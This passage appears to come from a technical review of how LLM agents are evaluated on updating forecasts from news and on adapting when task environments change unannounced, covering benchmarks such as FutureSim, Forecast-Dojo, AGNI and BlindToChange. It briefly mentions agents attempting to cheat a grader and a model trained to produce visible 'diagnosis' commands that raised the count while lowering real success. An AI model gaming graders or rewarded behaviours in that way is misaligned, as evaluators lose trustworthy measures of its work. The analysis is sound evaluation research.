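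He et al. found entrenchment across forecasting questions, debates about values and reviews of academic papers. Where true answers were available, higher slopes were associated with worse Brier scores. But they usually compared a model's belief at the beginning of its answer with its belief at the end, as judged by a second model. Their results are therefore mostly about how models become more convinced of a view while writing an answer, and less about how an agent responds to weeks of news.

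By contrast, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found that five leading models all overreacted to new data, most strongly after the first batch of results. The models chose chemistry or biology experiments in batches and received the results of each batch before choosing the next. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs in two ways, from their written reasoning and from the experiments they chose, and applied both the movement test and the slope test.

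Akke and colleagues also corrected for a measurement error that affects both tests. If a belief is measured too high by chance, the next measurement will probably be lower, even if the model's view hasn't changed. This apparent reversal makes a rational agent seem to overreact. The models still overreacted after the correction. The same error can't easily explain the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, because independent measurement noise would push their slopes down, not up.

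The two results may both be right. Akke and colleagues note that earlier studies found entrenchment where models had rich background knowledge and no new data, and overreaction where they had little background knowledge and weak data. An agent following the news has rich background knowledge and plenty of new data, so neither result shows how it will behave. In Goel and colleagues' FutureSim run with a frozen archive, GPT 5.5 kept increasing its confidence without new evidence until its Brier skill score fell below zero, which suggests entrenchment when news is missing. The movement test would be easy to add to any replay, since it needs only the forecasts researchers have already saved.

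### When a model decides which answers match

Every FutureSim score depends on whether a second model, the matcher, accepts an agent's wording as the true answer. In the shorter scoring formula, accepting an answer adds 2p(o), so rejecting a correct one lowers the score by that amount. If the matcher failed to match "Balen" to Balendra Shah, the Nepal forecast's score would fall from 0.509 to −0.171. One such mistake changes the average over 330 questions by only about 0.002, but repeated mistakes could matter, especially if one agent's style of answering causes more of them than another's.

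There is good evidence that models can grade answers against a reference answer, though it comes from exam questions. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement with correct grading on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On mathematics problems, DeepSeek V3 scored 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. On science and general-knowledge questions, the better grading models agreed with human graders about as closely as the human graders agreed with each other. Changing the grading model made little difference to how the tested models ranked.

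They also show why lists of options are worth avoiding. A small model trained on the answer options alone, without seeing the questions, chose correctly 41% of the time on a test with ten options per question, so the wrong options were evidently easy to spot. Forecast-Dojo's lists are probably less vulnerable, because people wrote them for a market before anyone knew the outcome.

The exam results may not fully apply to news questions. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with one specific correct answer, which removed more than half of the questions, and they didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague or multiple answers. News questions often have answers at several levels of detail. FutureSim's matcher accepts answers that are more specific than the recorded one, so both "5 March" and "12 March" could match a recorded answer of "March".

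That would break the proof that the rule is proper, which assumes that the named answers are all different and that at most one can match. Suppose an agent lists Shah under three spellings with 0.2 each, and the matcher accepts all three. Applied literally, the formula gives 1 − 3 × 0.64 = −0.92, while a single entry at 0.6 would score 0.84. FutureSim has a prompt for merging answers that mean the same thing before scoring, so the result also depends on how well the model merges them. The penalty for placeholders is clearer. If GPT 5.5 had put its spare 0.23 on "someone else" instead of leaving it unassigned, which carries no penalty, it would certainly have lost 0.053.

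Exact matching avoids these judgements but creates its own errors. Forecast-Dojo requires agents to copy each option's label exactly, and a mistyped label counts as a wrong answer. Ye and colleagues found that models which recorded more new evidence also improved their forecasts more, but the correlation fell from 0.74 with exact matching to 0.60 when they ignored typographical differences.

The most useful check is for a person to review the matcher's decisions on answers with high probabilities, because a mistake there affects the score most. Evaluators should also rescore the saved forecasts with a different matcher. If two agents swap ranks, the difference between their scores is too small to rely on.

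## Separating good updating from good starting knowledge

An agent can finish with a high score because its model started with a lot of relevant knowledge, because it searches well, or because it revises its forecasts well. In FutureSim, GPT 5.5 had the best forecasts at both the start and the end, and it was the only agent that began with a Brier skill score above zero. Its final lead is therefore weak evidence that it handles news better than the other agents.

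An evaluator can measure how much an agent improved during a run without running it again. The evaluator scores the first-day forecasts as if the agent had never changed them, then subtracts that score from the final score. But an agent that starts badly has more room to improve, and the gain could have come from incoming news, more searching through old articles, or seeing how earlier questions turned out. Separating these causes requires rerunning the agent with one thing changed at a time.

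### Giving every agent the same starting forecasts

Goel and colleagues started all five agents from the first-day forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest agent. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro then improved by similar amounts. GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen3.6 Plus barely raised its Brier skill score. In ordinary runs, GPT 5.5 finishes far ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so much of that lead probably comes from better first forecasts.

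No agent got back to zero, the score for making no forecasts, even though the environment reported their negative scores to them as questions resolved. This is a striking failure, because escaping a negative average takes no knowledge of the news. Let *a* be the average probability an agent gives the true answer, and *b* the average sum of its squared probabilities. Its average score is then 2*a* − *b*. If it multiplies every probability by a factor *s*, the average becomes

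2*sa* − *s*²*b*

which is positive for any *s* between 0 and 2*a*/*b*. Suppose *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.30, for an average of −0.10. Halving every probability changes the average to 0.10 − 0.075 = 0.025. An agent couldn't repair questions that had already resolved, but it could have scaled down its forecasts on all the others once the early results showed that it was overconfident.

Some of what Goel and colleagues describe as anchoring to the initial forecasts may come from the harness. This experiment used the improved harness, which instructs agents to leave forecasts alone without new evidence. An agent following that instruction would keep a bad forecast whenever the news contained nothing relevant. Rerunning the experiment without the instruction would show how much of the apparent anchoring it explains.

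The experiment also gives the agents the same starting forecasts but not the same knowledge. GPT 5.5 still had everything it learned in training, and it could have used that to replace Qwen's forecasts on the first day. The agents chose different questions to revisit, but this doesn't seem to explain the results, since they ranked in the same order on the 46 questions that all of them revised.

### Taking away the news

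When Goel and colleagues ran GPT 5.5 with no new articles after the first day, it got 17.9% of the questions right instead of 24.8%, or about 59 instead of 82. The 17.9% reflects more than starting knowledge, because the agent could still search the old archive for three simulated months. It presumably also still saw the answers to resolved questions, since the researchers describe removing only the articles. The 6.9-percentage-point difference is therefore a fair estimate of what the new articles contributed to its top answers.

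The frozen archive also tests whether an agent can leave a forecast unchanged. In this run, GPT 5.5's rising confidence pushed its Brier skill score below zero, so it would have scored better if it had stopped updating on the first day.

### Asking each question separately

GPT 5.5 scored 31.2% (about 103 questions) when asked each question separately, one day before resolution. This gives a rough idea of how much it could have gained from the news if it had used all of it well. From a baseline of 17.9%, the possible gain was 13.3 percentage points. GPT 5.5 scored 24.8% in the full simulation, a gain of 6.9 points, or about half (0.52) of the possible gain.

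That figure is only 23 questions out of 44, so getting five more or five fewer right in the full simulation would change it to 64% or 41%.

A bigger problem is that the separate runs changed more than the flow of information. The agent had a prompt about a single question, a context window free of other questions, and no earlier forecast to stick to. These advantages would probably have raised its accuracy even with the old archive. The run that would measure this is missing:

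| GPT 5.5's accuracy | Full simulation | Each question separately |
|---|---|---|
| First-day archive only | 17.9% | Not reported |
| Archive with daily news | 24.8% | 31.2% |

If the missing figure were 22%, for example, the news would raise the accuracy of an agent working on one question at a time by 9.2 points. The 6.9 points in the full simulation would then be three quarters of the possible gain. But Goel and colleagues call 31.2% a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy, and if the true best is higher, the share captured would be smaller.

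Measured by Brier skill score, however, GPT 5.5 captured nearly all of the available gain, because its score was not significantly better in the separate runs. The researchers explain that the agent named the right answer more often when asked separately but spread its probabilities poorly. The claim that the agent uses only half of the news is therefore true, at best, of its top answers.

### Separating search from judgement

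Goel and colleagues also limited GPT 5.5 to the results of one search per question, again one day before resolution, with the question's title as the query. Its accuracy was roughly 16%, about half its accuracy with free searching. This is close to the 17.9% from searching freely in the frozen archive, which only had news from before Christmas. The single-search agent's Brier skill score was also strongly negative, so it didn't lower its confidence to match how little it had read.

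A low score in a replay can therefore come from poor searching by an agent that interprets evidence well. To compare interpretation alone, an evaluator has to give every agent the same articles, as ForecastGym does. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates searching from interpretation within the agent. One group of models gathers and saves evidence while a question is open, and another group forecasts from it. The researchers retrained only the forecasting models, so better searching couldn't explain any improvement. Two rounds of training lowered one small model's Brier score from 0.651 to 0.630. Evaluators can use the same design by keeping the saved articles fixed and changing the model that reads them.

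### Comparing forecasts on fixed dates

Forecast-Dojo measures starting knowledge more directly, by having each model forecast without any tools. Its results show that a final score can be a misleading measure of how much a model gains from research. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best Brier score with research tools and no notebook, 0.554, but the tools improved its score by only 0.096, the smallest gain of the 12 models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had the worst score with tools, 0.699, but the largest gain, 0.197.

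Neither ranking measures updating alone. GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge ran to February 2026, so it had little to catch up on for events that began in March. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.896, much worse than the 0.771 from giving every outcome equal probability, so it could improve a lot just by making fewer wild guesses. About a fifth of its forecasts with tools were unusable, but these were scored as equal probabilities, so even they counted as an improvement.

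The fixed dates also make it possible to follow the same events through time. Ye and colleagues divided each event's forecast dates into thirds and averaged the Brier scores across the 12 models:

| Forecasts | Early third | Late third | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without tools | About 0.769 | About 0.769 | About 0 |
| Models with tools | 0.670 | 0.606 | 0.064 |
| Models with tools and a notebook | 0.671 | 0.612 | 0.059 |
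| Market prices | 0.597 | 0.438 | 0.159 |

Without tools, scores stayed flat as the deadline approached, so the questions didn't become easier just because less time remained. The improvement with tools must therefore come from the articles.

This doesn't show that the models revised their beliefs well. Models without a notebook start from scratch on each date and have no earlier forecast to revise, yet they improved slightly more than models with a notebook. The rising curves in FutureSim call for the same caution, because later evidence is better and can help even an agent with no memory. An agent that carries its beliefs forward and revises them well should do at least as well as one that starts afresh from the same archive. In Forecast-Dojo, the notebook improved the overall Brier score for six models and worsened it for the other six.

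The market comparison suggests that the agents leave a lot of information unused. They were 0.073 behind the market in the early third and 0.168 behind in the late third, so more than half of the final gap developed as events unfolded. Traders' extra sources probably explain some of this, and the schedule may overstate the market's lead by favouring days when prices have just moved.

### Matching improvement to new evidence

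If agents respond to news, their forecasts should improve most when there is the most news. Ye and colleagues tested this with an evidence index based on the agents' notebooks, which list each piece of evidence with its date. They counted the entries dated between each pair of successive forecast dates. They excluded old articles that an agent discovered late and entries copied forward from an earlier notebook.

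The evidence index for each model's forecasts was the average count from the other models' notebooks. If the model's own notes had been included, a model that both took more notes and forecast better could have created the pattern by itself. On this index, a quarter of the steps between dates had fewer than about 1.5 new pieces of evidence, and a quarter had more than about 4.

The agents' gains were larger where the most new evidence appeared (0.071) than where the least did (0.007). Forecasts without tools changed little in any quarter, so the difference didn't arise just because questions were easier in busy periods. This is good evidence that the agents respond to what they read, but it doesn't show that they respond by the right amount, since they could still be updating half as much as they should. The index also counts items without weighing their importance, and it misses any evidence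 that no model wrote down.

The link between recording evidence and improving rests on a capture measure, κ, which compares a model's own count of new evidence with the index. It is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the origin:

κ = Σ (own count × index) / Σ (index)²

Suppose the other models recorded an average of 2 new items at one step and 4 at another, while this model recorded 1 and 5. Its κ is (1 × 2 + 5 × 4) / (4 + 16) = 1.1, so by this measure it recorded about 10% more than its peers. The actual κ values ranged from 0.36 to 1.74.

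Across the 12 models, κ had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the improvement from the first forecast to the last. The correlation was only 0.31 for the number of searches and 0.49 for the number of articles opened. Good adaptation may depend more on recognising evidence and writing it down than on searching a lot.

With only twelve data points, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.3 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.74, and about −0.1 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.49. These ranges overlap too much to establish that recording evidence matters more than opening articles. Looser label matching lowers the main correlation to 0.60, and its range then starts near zero.

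The models aren't independent either. Three are versions of GPT-5 and two are versions of Claude Opus, and a generally stronger model would probably take better notes and make better forecasts even if neither caused the other. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship is only correlational and that the notebooks are self-reported. One could test this directly by giving a weak model the evidence list from a strong model's notebook and measuring how much its forecasts improve.

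### Making agents write down their beliefs

Some researchers have tried to improve updating by having the agent keep an explicit record of its beliefs. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) built an agent that researches a yes-or-no question in up to ten steps. At each step, the agent writes down a probability, the main evidence for and against, and what it still needs to find out, and then chooses its next search.

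Murphy compared this agent with a version that kept no such record, on 400 forecasts from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws questions from prediction markets and data series. He scored both with the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which perfect forecasts earn 100 and always answering 50% earns 50. The record raised the index by 3.0 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an error range of 2.0 to 4.3, and by 2.0 points for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, but brought no clear gain for GPT-5.4.

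For Gemini 3.1 Pro, most of the gain came from market questions, where the prompt included the current market price. Copying that price would have scored 81.5. The agent scored 78.9 without the record, so its research made a good starting forecast worse. With the record it scored 84.2, and its repeated runs on the same question agreed much more closely. The record may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the agent from moving its forecast away from the price without good reason, which is valuable but different from responding better to news. Murphy also suggests the record may have led to better searches.

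The agent's updates are only loosely Bayesian, because the model simply writes down a new probability. Murphy also tried using Bayes' rule, which gives the correct revision when the forecaster knows how likely the evidence would be under each outcome. A model gave each search result two ratings from 0 to 10, one for how typical it would be if the event were going to happen and one for how typical it would be if the event weren't. Murphy added 0.5 to both ratings to avoid dividing by zero. Ratings of 8 and 4 give a ratio of 8.5/4.5, or about 1.9, which would move a forecast from 50% to 65%. Successive search results often repeat the same information, so Murphy shrank each update. With the best setting for this shrinkage, the same ratings move the forecast only to 56%.

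Given the same evidence on 80 questions, the best version of this method scored 65.7 and the model's own judgement scored 70.4, compared with 63.1 for the starting forecasts. The method probably scored lower than the model's judgement because the ratings are a crude substitute for real likelihoods, not because of a flaw in Bayes' rule.

One of Murphy's examples shows how an index of newly dated evidence can miss a good revision. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. After finding Donald Trump's order renaming the Gulf of Mexico, the agent raised its forecast to 65% and kept it there through several inconclusive searches. It then submitted 28% without finding anything new, because it had put together signs that the site used static maps, which can take years to update. The answer was no, so the revision improved the forecast.

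In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026), the agent decides when to update its record. The harness then deletes the pages the agent has read and restarts it with only the question and the record. On 126 Polymarket questions, this lowered the Brier score of an untrained 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.221 to 0.193. (Always answering 50% would score 0.25.) During part of the later training, a second model graded the agent's research and reasoning without access to the outcomes. This training brought the score to 0.147, close to the market's 0.134. Training therefore improved the score more than the harness did, although 126 questions are too few for precise comparisons.

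They also scored the first and last records of each research session, which helps separate an early belief from later revisions. On the Polymarket questions, the trained model's Brier score improved from 0.177 to 0.147. But more research didn't always help. On ForecastBench, a model trained by a different method became more confident during its sessions while its score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183.

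In some good revisions, the agent also relied on other people's judgement. One question was whether anyone would say "leprechaun" in an episode of the television series *President Curtis*. The agent began at 4% because the word is rare, then rose to 94% after learning that a central character was half leprechaun and finding a high price for "yes" on Polymarket. The answer was yes, but the agent had explicitly used the price, so its score doesn't show how well it would have interpreted the other evidence alone.

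In both projects, each research session takes place on a single date, so the agent sees new evidence but the world doesn't change while it works. Forecast-Dojo's notebook is a closer test of tracking events over weeks, and its mixed results are a reason to doubt that these gains would fully carry over to that task.

### The smallest set of controls

A claim that an agent adapts to news needs at least two comparisons with its ordinary run. Rerunning the agent with a frozen archive shows whether it benefits from new articles and whether it can keep its forecasts unchanged when there are none. Forecasts made from scratch, on the same dates and with the same archive, show whether the agent's earlier beliefs help or hurt. These forecasts should have the same limits on searching and reasoning per question as the ordinary run, or the comparison will also measure the effect of extra effort.

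To claim that one agent revises better than another, an evaluator should also start both from the same forecasts, once from a poor set and once from a good one. FutureSim used only a poor set, so an agent could score better by changing almost anything. Starting from a good set would show whether an agent revises too readily. If the claim is about interpreting evidence, the agents also need to read the same articles.

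Evaluators should repeat each run and report both accuracy and the Brier score, because the two can conflict as sharply as they did for GPT 5.5. Reruns without memory or with less reasoning can help explain a result, and paired tasks like those of Singh and colleagues can test how an agent responds to one deliberate change. A basic claim about adapting to news doesn't require either. A single set of the four full FutureSim runs (ordinary, frozen, poor start and good start) would cost about $200 to $600 per agent with the cheaper models, plus the cost of grading and the fresh forecasts.

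## Testing whether agents notice a change and revise their plans

When the news changes, a forecaster only has to change a number, but an agent carrying out a task may have to abandon its plan. The cause may also be something nobody told it to watch. A FutureSim agent can tell from the question that events in Nepal matter, whereas an instruction to save a report to a folder gives an agent no hint that the folder's permissions have changed.

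### Breaking a plan that used to work

Singh and colleagues test this with pairs of command-line tasks that have the same goal but differ in one condition. Their software for making the pairs, AGNI, works in five steps:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts an existing task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt passes the grader, a set of automatic tests.
2. A model reads the attempts and lists what they took for granted without any promise in the instructions. For example, a solution may have written its output to a folder called /workspace, assuming that it could save files there.
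3. A model changes the environment to make one of these assumptions false, such as by making /workspace read-only. The instructions and the standard for success stay the same, and nobody tells the agent about the change.
4. AGNI checks that the original reference solution now fails and that a new one, adapted to the change, passes.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt passes, every passing attempt deals with the change, and none of the eight tries to cheat the grader.

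An agent could adapt to the read-only folder by restoring its write permission and carrying on. Any other legitimate way of finishing the task also counts.

Singh and colleagues compare success rates on the original task, the changed task, and the changed task with the change described in the instructions. They define three measures:

adaptation gap = original − changed

disclosure gain = changed, with disclosure − changed

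recovery fraction = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap

Suppose an agent solves 90% of the original tasks and 60% of the changed ones, but 80% of the latter when told what changed. Its adaptation gap is 30 points, its disclosure gain is 20 points, and its recovery fraction is two thirds.

The experiment tested seven models on 345 pairs of tasks from three collections, with five attempts at each task. The table gives success rates on the original and changed tasks, in per cent. The last column is the adaptation gap on Terminal-Bench 2 divided by the original success rate.

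| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 | Share of successes lost on Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 | 39% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 | 18% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 | 53% |
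| Grok 4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 | 59% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 | 67% |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 | 29% |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in all three collections. Newer models would probably do better on both kinds of task, so the sizes of the gaps may already be out of date.

### How the adaptation gap can mislead

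A weak agent can have a small gap because it has few successes to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, gpt-oss-120b had a smaller gap than GPT-5.4-mini (14.7 points versus 29.3) but lost a larger share of its successes (over half versus under two fifths). Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 3 had similar gaps of 12.4 and 14.3 points, but Kimi lost a sixth of its successes and Mistral lost two thirds. Evaluators should always report both success rates along with the gap.

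GPT-5.5's results need extra caution because the model helped build and screen the tasks. AGNI discarded any task that GPT-5.5 failed eight times out of eight, before or after the change, which inflates its scores. But the changes target assumptions in GPT-5.5's own solutions, so they could disrupt GPT-5.5 more than a model that solves the tasks differently. This second bias is probably small, since the other models also used the changed component in over 90% of their attempts.

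The gaps also don't measure how often ordinary changes make agents fail. AGNI's prompts specify that changes should lower the success rate of a less careful agent, and step 4 removes any change that leaves the original solution working. Most software updates would leave most plans intact, but AGNI measures only what happens when a change breaks the plan, and only for changes that GPT-5.5 can sometimes overcome.

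### Seeing a change without diagnosing it

On the Endless Terminals pairs, disclosing the change recovered 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1%. This recovery should not all be attributed to identifying the change, because disclosure also tells the agent about the change before it has made a plan, so it never has to abandon a half-finished approach. Disclosing the change only after the agent's first failed attempt at a step would separate these two benefits.

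To help show where agents go wrong, a model based on GPT-5.5 read the transcript of each attempt and marked whether the agent treated the evidence as unexpected (recognition), identified what was different (diagnosis), and got past the obstacle (revision).

| Share of attempts on changed Endless Terminals tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised something unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
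| Diagnosed the change | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the plan successfully | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two agents noticed that something was wrong equally often. After that, GPT-5.5 nearly always found the cause and a way round it, while Grok 4.20 often did not. GPT-5.5's remaining failures seem to come mostly from not noticing the problem, which happened in about a fifth of its attempts, so better diagnosis would help it little.

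Two transcripts show the difference between recognizing a problem and diagnosing it. The task was to count the lines containing certain words in log files. AGNI had saved the files in a text encoding that puts an extra byte between letters, so an ordinary search found nothing. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini doubted the zero counts, inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and got the right totals. In another, the generally stronger GPT-5.5 also doubted the zeros but repeated the search and reported that the words weren't there.

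Weaker agents were more likely to try the same thing again. Grok 4.20 repeated a failed approach, or a superficial variation on it, in 40.7% of attempts, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. Diagnosing the obstacle also seems to make a revised plan more likely to work. Grok completed the task 64% of the time when it revised its plan after a diagnosis, but only 20% of the time when it revised without one. Some of this difference may be because obstacles that are easy to diagnose are also easy to get round.

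More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success on the changed tasks rose from 41.5% at its lowest reasoning setting to 61.9% at its highest, and its gap narrowed from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi K2.6 did best at its medium setting, and its gap was widest at its highest setting.

### Training on changed tasks

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 8,000 command-line tasks. Before training, it solved 36.3% of the original Endless Terminals test tasks and 7.1% of the changed ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for passing the grader, raised these figures to 56.9% and 11.1%. Both before and after training, the model's success rate on changed tasks was about a fifth of its rate on the originals, so the growth in the gap from 29.2 to 45.8 points doesn't mean that it became worse at adapting.

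A second method, ECHO, also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. It raised the success rates to 68.7% and 26.3%. The gap was again wider than before training, at 42.4 points, although the model now kept 38% of its successes. Singh and colleagues correctly conclude that neither method narrows the gap, but judging ECHO by the gap alone makes a real improvement look like a failure.

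Training on changed tasks helped more. The researchers used 4,000 original tasks and a changed version of each, which kept the total at 8,000. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model solved 59.8% of the original test tasks and 29.5% of the changed ones, about half the original rate. On TB-Lite's changed tasks, its success rate rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%. The test tasks were new to the model, but AGNI had made the changes for both training and testing, so the model may have learned the kinds of change AGNI tends to make.

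The model's success on the changed Endless Terminals tasks rose further, to 37.9%, when it also had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. The researchers then tried rewarding this behaviour directly, in one case by giving credit for trying new fixes after a failure and a diagnosis. With that reward, the model soon followed 88.2% of its failures with a command labelled as diagnosis or revision, up from 31.5%. But 41.2% of its commands failed, up from 17.0%, and its success on the changed tasks fell to 25.1%. Evaluators shouldn't give credit for visible diagnosis, just as they shouldn't give credit for how often a forecaster revises.

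### Changes that produce no error message

Agents in AGNI's tasks usually get some sign of trouble, such as a failed command or an odd result, but many changes in the world come with no sign. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether agents with web search look for such changes when a request doesn't mention them.

The test includes a direct and an indirect request for each recent event. One event is the death of the computer scientist Tony Hoare on 5 March 2026. In the direct request, the agent has to say whether he is alive. In the indirect request, it has to suggest veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to an anthology on programming languages. Hoare would be an obvious suggestion for an agent that relied on its training.

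The events are 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from public office, drawn from the public database Wikidata. All occurred between February and June 2026, after the models' reported knowledge cutoffs. For each model, Phukan and colleagues kept an indirect request only if the model recommended the person in all three attempts with search off. They then turned search on and counted a response as correct if it no longer recommended the person.

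At high reasoning effort, agents using their own company's search tools were nearly always right about a death when asked directly. Their accuracy on the indirect requests was lower by a median of 27.5 percentage points for deaths and 15.0 for departures from office. At low effort, the median gaps were 40.5 and 18.7 points. (The paper's abstract describes the gap as being as high as 27.5 points, but that is the median for deaths at high effort. Individual models' gaps in that condition ranged from 8.0 points for GPT-5.4 to 51.5 for MiMo V2.5 Pro.)

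To find the cause, the researchers put all the models in one harness with the same search tool and classified every failure on the indirect requests. An agent could fail by never running a search that might reveal the change, by searching only for related matters such as the person's recent appearances, by searching for the change without finding it, or by finding the evidence and recommending the person anyway. In more than half of the failures, the agent didn't check directly for the change. For deaths, in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and reasoning effort, at least 75% of failures involved no search that could have revealed the death.

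Agents skipped these searches even though the harness gave them the date and their knowledge cutoff and included an instruction to search before answering possibly time-sensitive questions. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 23% of the indirect requests about deaths. When it searched at least twice, it was right 78% of the time, close to the other models' accuracy. More reasoning improved accuracy almost entirely by leading agents to search. For deaths, it reduced failures in which the agent ran no relevant search by 28.9 percentage points on average and raised accuracy by 28.1 points.

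The gap may be smaller for departures from office because officeholders change routinely, so agents are more inclined to check. An agent that checks only facts that change often would still miss deaths, which are rare but make a recommendation useless.

BlindToChange overstates how often agents make this mistake in ordinary use, because it keeps only the requests for which a model would reliably name the wrong person. Its scoring may also overcount the changes agents discover, since an agent that searches for other candidates may leave Hoare out without learning that he has died.

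Forecasting tests like FutureSim resemble BlindToChange's direct requests, since every question tells the agent what to investigate. These tests can show whether an agent returns to a question when news arrives, but not whether it would have realised on its own that it needed to ask the question.

### Rules that change partway through

Background knowledge matters a lot in BlindToChange. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reduces its role by making agents learn an invented rule, which then changes without warning.

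In each episode, the agent sees cases described by eight numbers and chooses one of four actions for each. The settings include finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. A hidden rule determines how good each action is, using only some of the eight numbers. The agent works through 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, it may invent up to 16 cases and see what every action would have earned. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule replaces one of the numbers it uses with another and reverses the effect of a third.

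The main score is 0 for choosing at random and 100 for always choosing the best action, with partial credit for good second choices. Across 256 episodes, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3, GPT-6 Sol 61.9 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 52.9. The other five models scored below 40.

Six models scored clearly better than chance before the change. Their scores fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it, and were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level in the last two batches.

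Wang and colleagues then reran the episodes with one thing altered at a time:

- Without the rule change, the average score rose by 6.2 points. Since the change affects only about half of each episode, this is equivalent to roughly 12 points on the later batches.
- When agents could keep the finished batches in view, the average rose by 9.4 points. The standard set-up deletes those cases and the agent's choices, leaving only the scores.
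- When agents had to investigate before every batch, they tried far more cases of their own (53.8 on average, up from 33.9), but the average score fell by 2.0 points.

The last two results suggest that agents learn well from evidence they are given but are poor at choosing what to test. However, many real agents can consult a log of their past work, so the standard set-up probably makes the task harder than it would be in practice.

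The researchers also asked agents to describe the rule before and after the change. In 36.3% of the episodes where they could compare the answers, the agent gave the same description both times. Agents were more likely to notice when different numbers began to matter than when a number's effect reversed.

A good way to detect a rule change is to repeat an old test and see whether the result changes. Agents that did this more often in an episode tended to identify the change better, though the correlation was modest (0.37 within models). DeepSeek repeated 16 old tests per episode and identified 44.5% of the changes, while Gemini repeated 10 and identified 63.7%, so an agent also has to interpret the new results correctly.

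### Invented and recorded changes

When researchers invent a change, they know exactly what changed and when, and they can run the same task without it. But the change has to happen while it can still affect the result. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) built a grid game in which the agent collects keys and leaves through a door. The rules shift every 25 steps, and the agent's abilities change every 100 steps. For example, its moves may start to fail more often. The four models that won regularly took 23 to 85 steps on average in the games they won, so most of their wins probably came before their abilities changed. The models' rankings also varied with the size of the grid. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that this reflects differences in how well the models adapt, but with 50 games per size, a success rate near 50% has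 a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the differences among the leading models.

Invented changes can also be unrealistic, even when they're controlled. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of AGNI's changes at least 4 out of 5 for plausibility, but it had also invented them. AdaExploreBench has better evidence because three people reviewed 40 of its episodes. They rated the plausibility of the settings 4.95 out of 5 and that of the reversed effects 4.09.

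*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of change. One part of the test adds up to four successive invented updates to each of 89 command-line tasks. In one series, the agent always has to publish a web page, but the deployment method, folder, permissions and rules for saving code change from version to version. Another part follows the real history of 12 software projects. The agent receives the code as it stood at some point and a description of the next improvement, and must write that improvement without breaking anything that already works. A third part concerns the changing preferences of simulated users.

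On average, eight models solved 43.6% of the command-line tasks and 27.9% of the steps in the software histories. They solved every version of a command-line task only 21.5% of the time. Any agent that sometimes fails will complete fewer whole series than single tasks, so this lower figure doesn't by itself show that agents struggle when environments keep changing, which is how Xu and colleagues interpret it. If every version had an independent 43.6% chance of success, an agent would complete only 1.6% of five-version series. The main results also combine the original and updated versions, so they can't show how much the updates lowered performance. Because every version comes with its own instructions, the agent doesn't have to discover most of the changes itself.

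With software histories, researchers can replay recorded changes even when the agent acts on its environment. After each step, Xu and colleagues discard the agent's code and apply what the real developers wrote, so the next recorded change still fits and one mistake doesn't affect the rest of the series. But the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own decisions, as it would when maintaining a real project. The projects' code is also public, so a model may have seen the developers' solution in training.

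Improvements on invented changes may not carry over to recorded ones. Xu and colleagues gave the agents a memory that records how their notes have changed and why. This memory raised average success by 2.4 points on the invented command-line updates but by only 0.4 on the recorded software histories. This is weak evidence, because the two parts used different harnesses and their tasks differ in many other ways.

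| Test | Source of the change | What the agent learns about it | Comparison without the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNI | Invented by a model | Nothing, except in the disclosed version | The original task |
| BlindToChange | Real deaths and departures from office | Nothing, except in the direct request | Approximate, with search switched off |
| AdaExploreBench | Invented by software and a model | Nothing | The same episode with a fixed rule |
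| EvoArena, command line | Invented updates | New instructions for each version | None in the main results |
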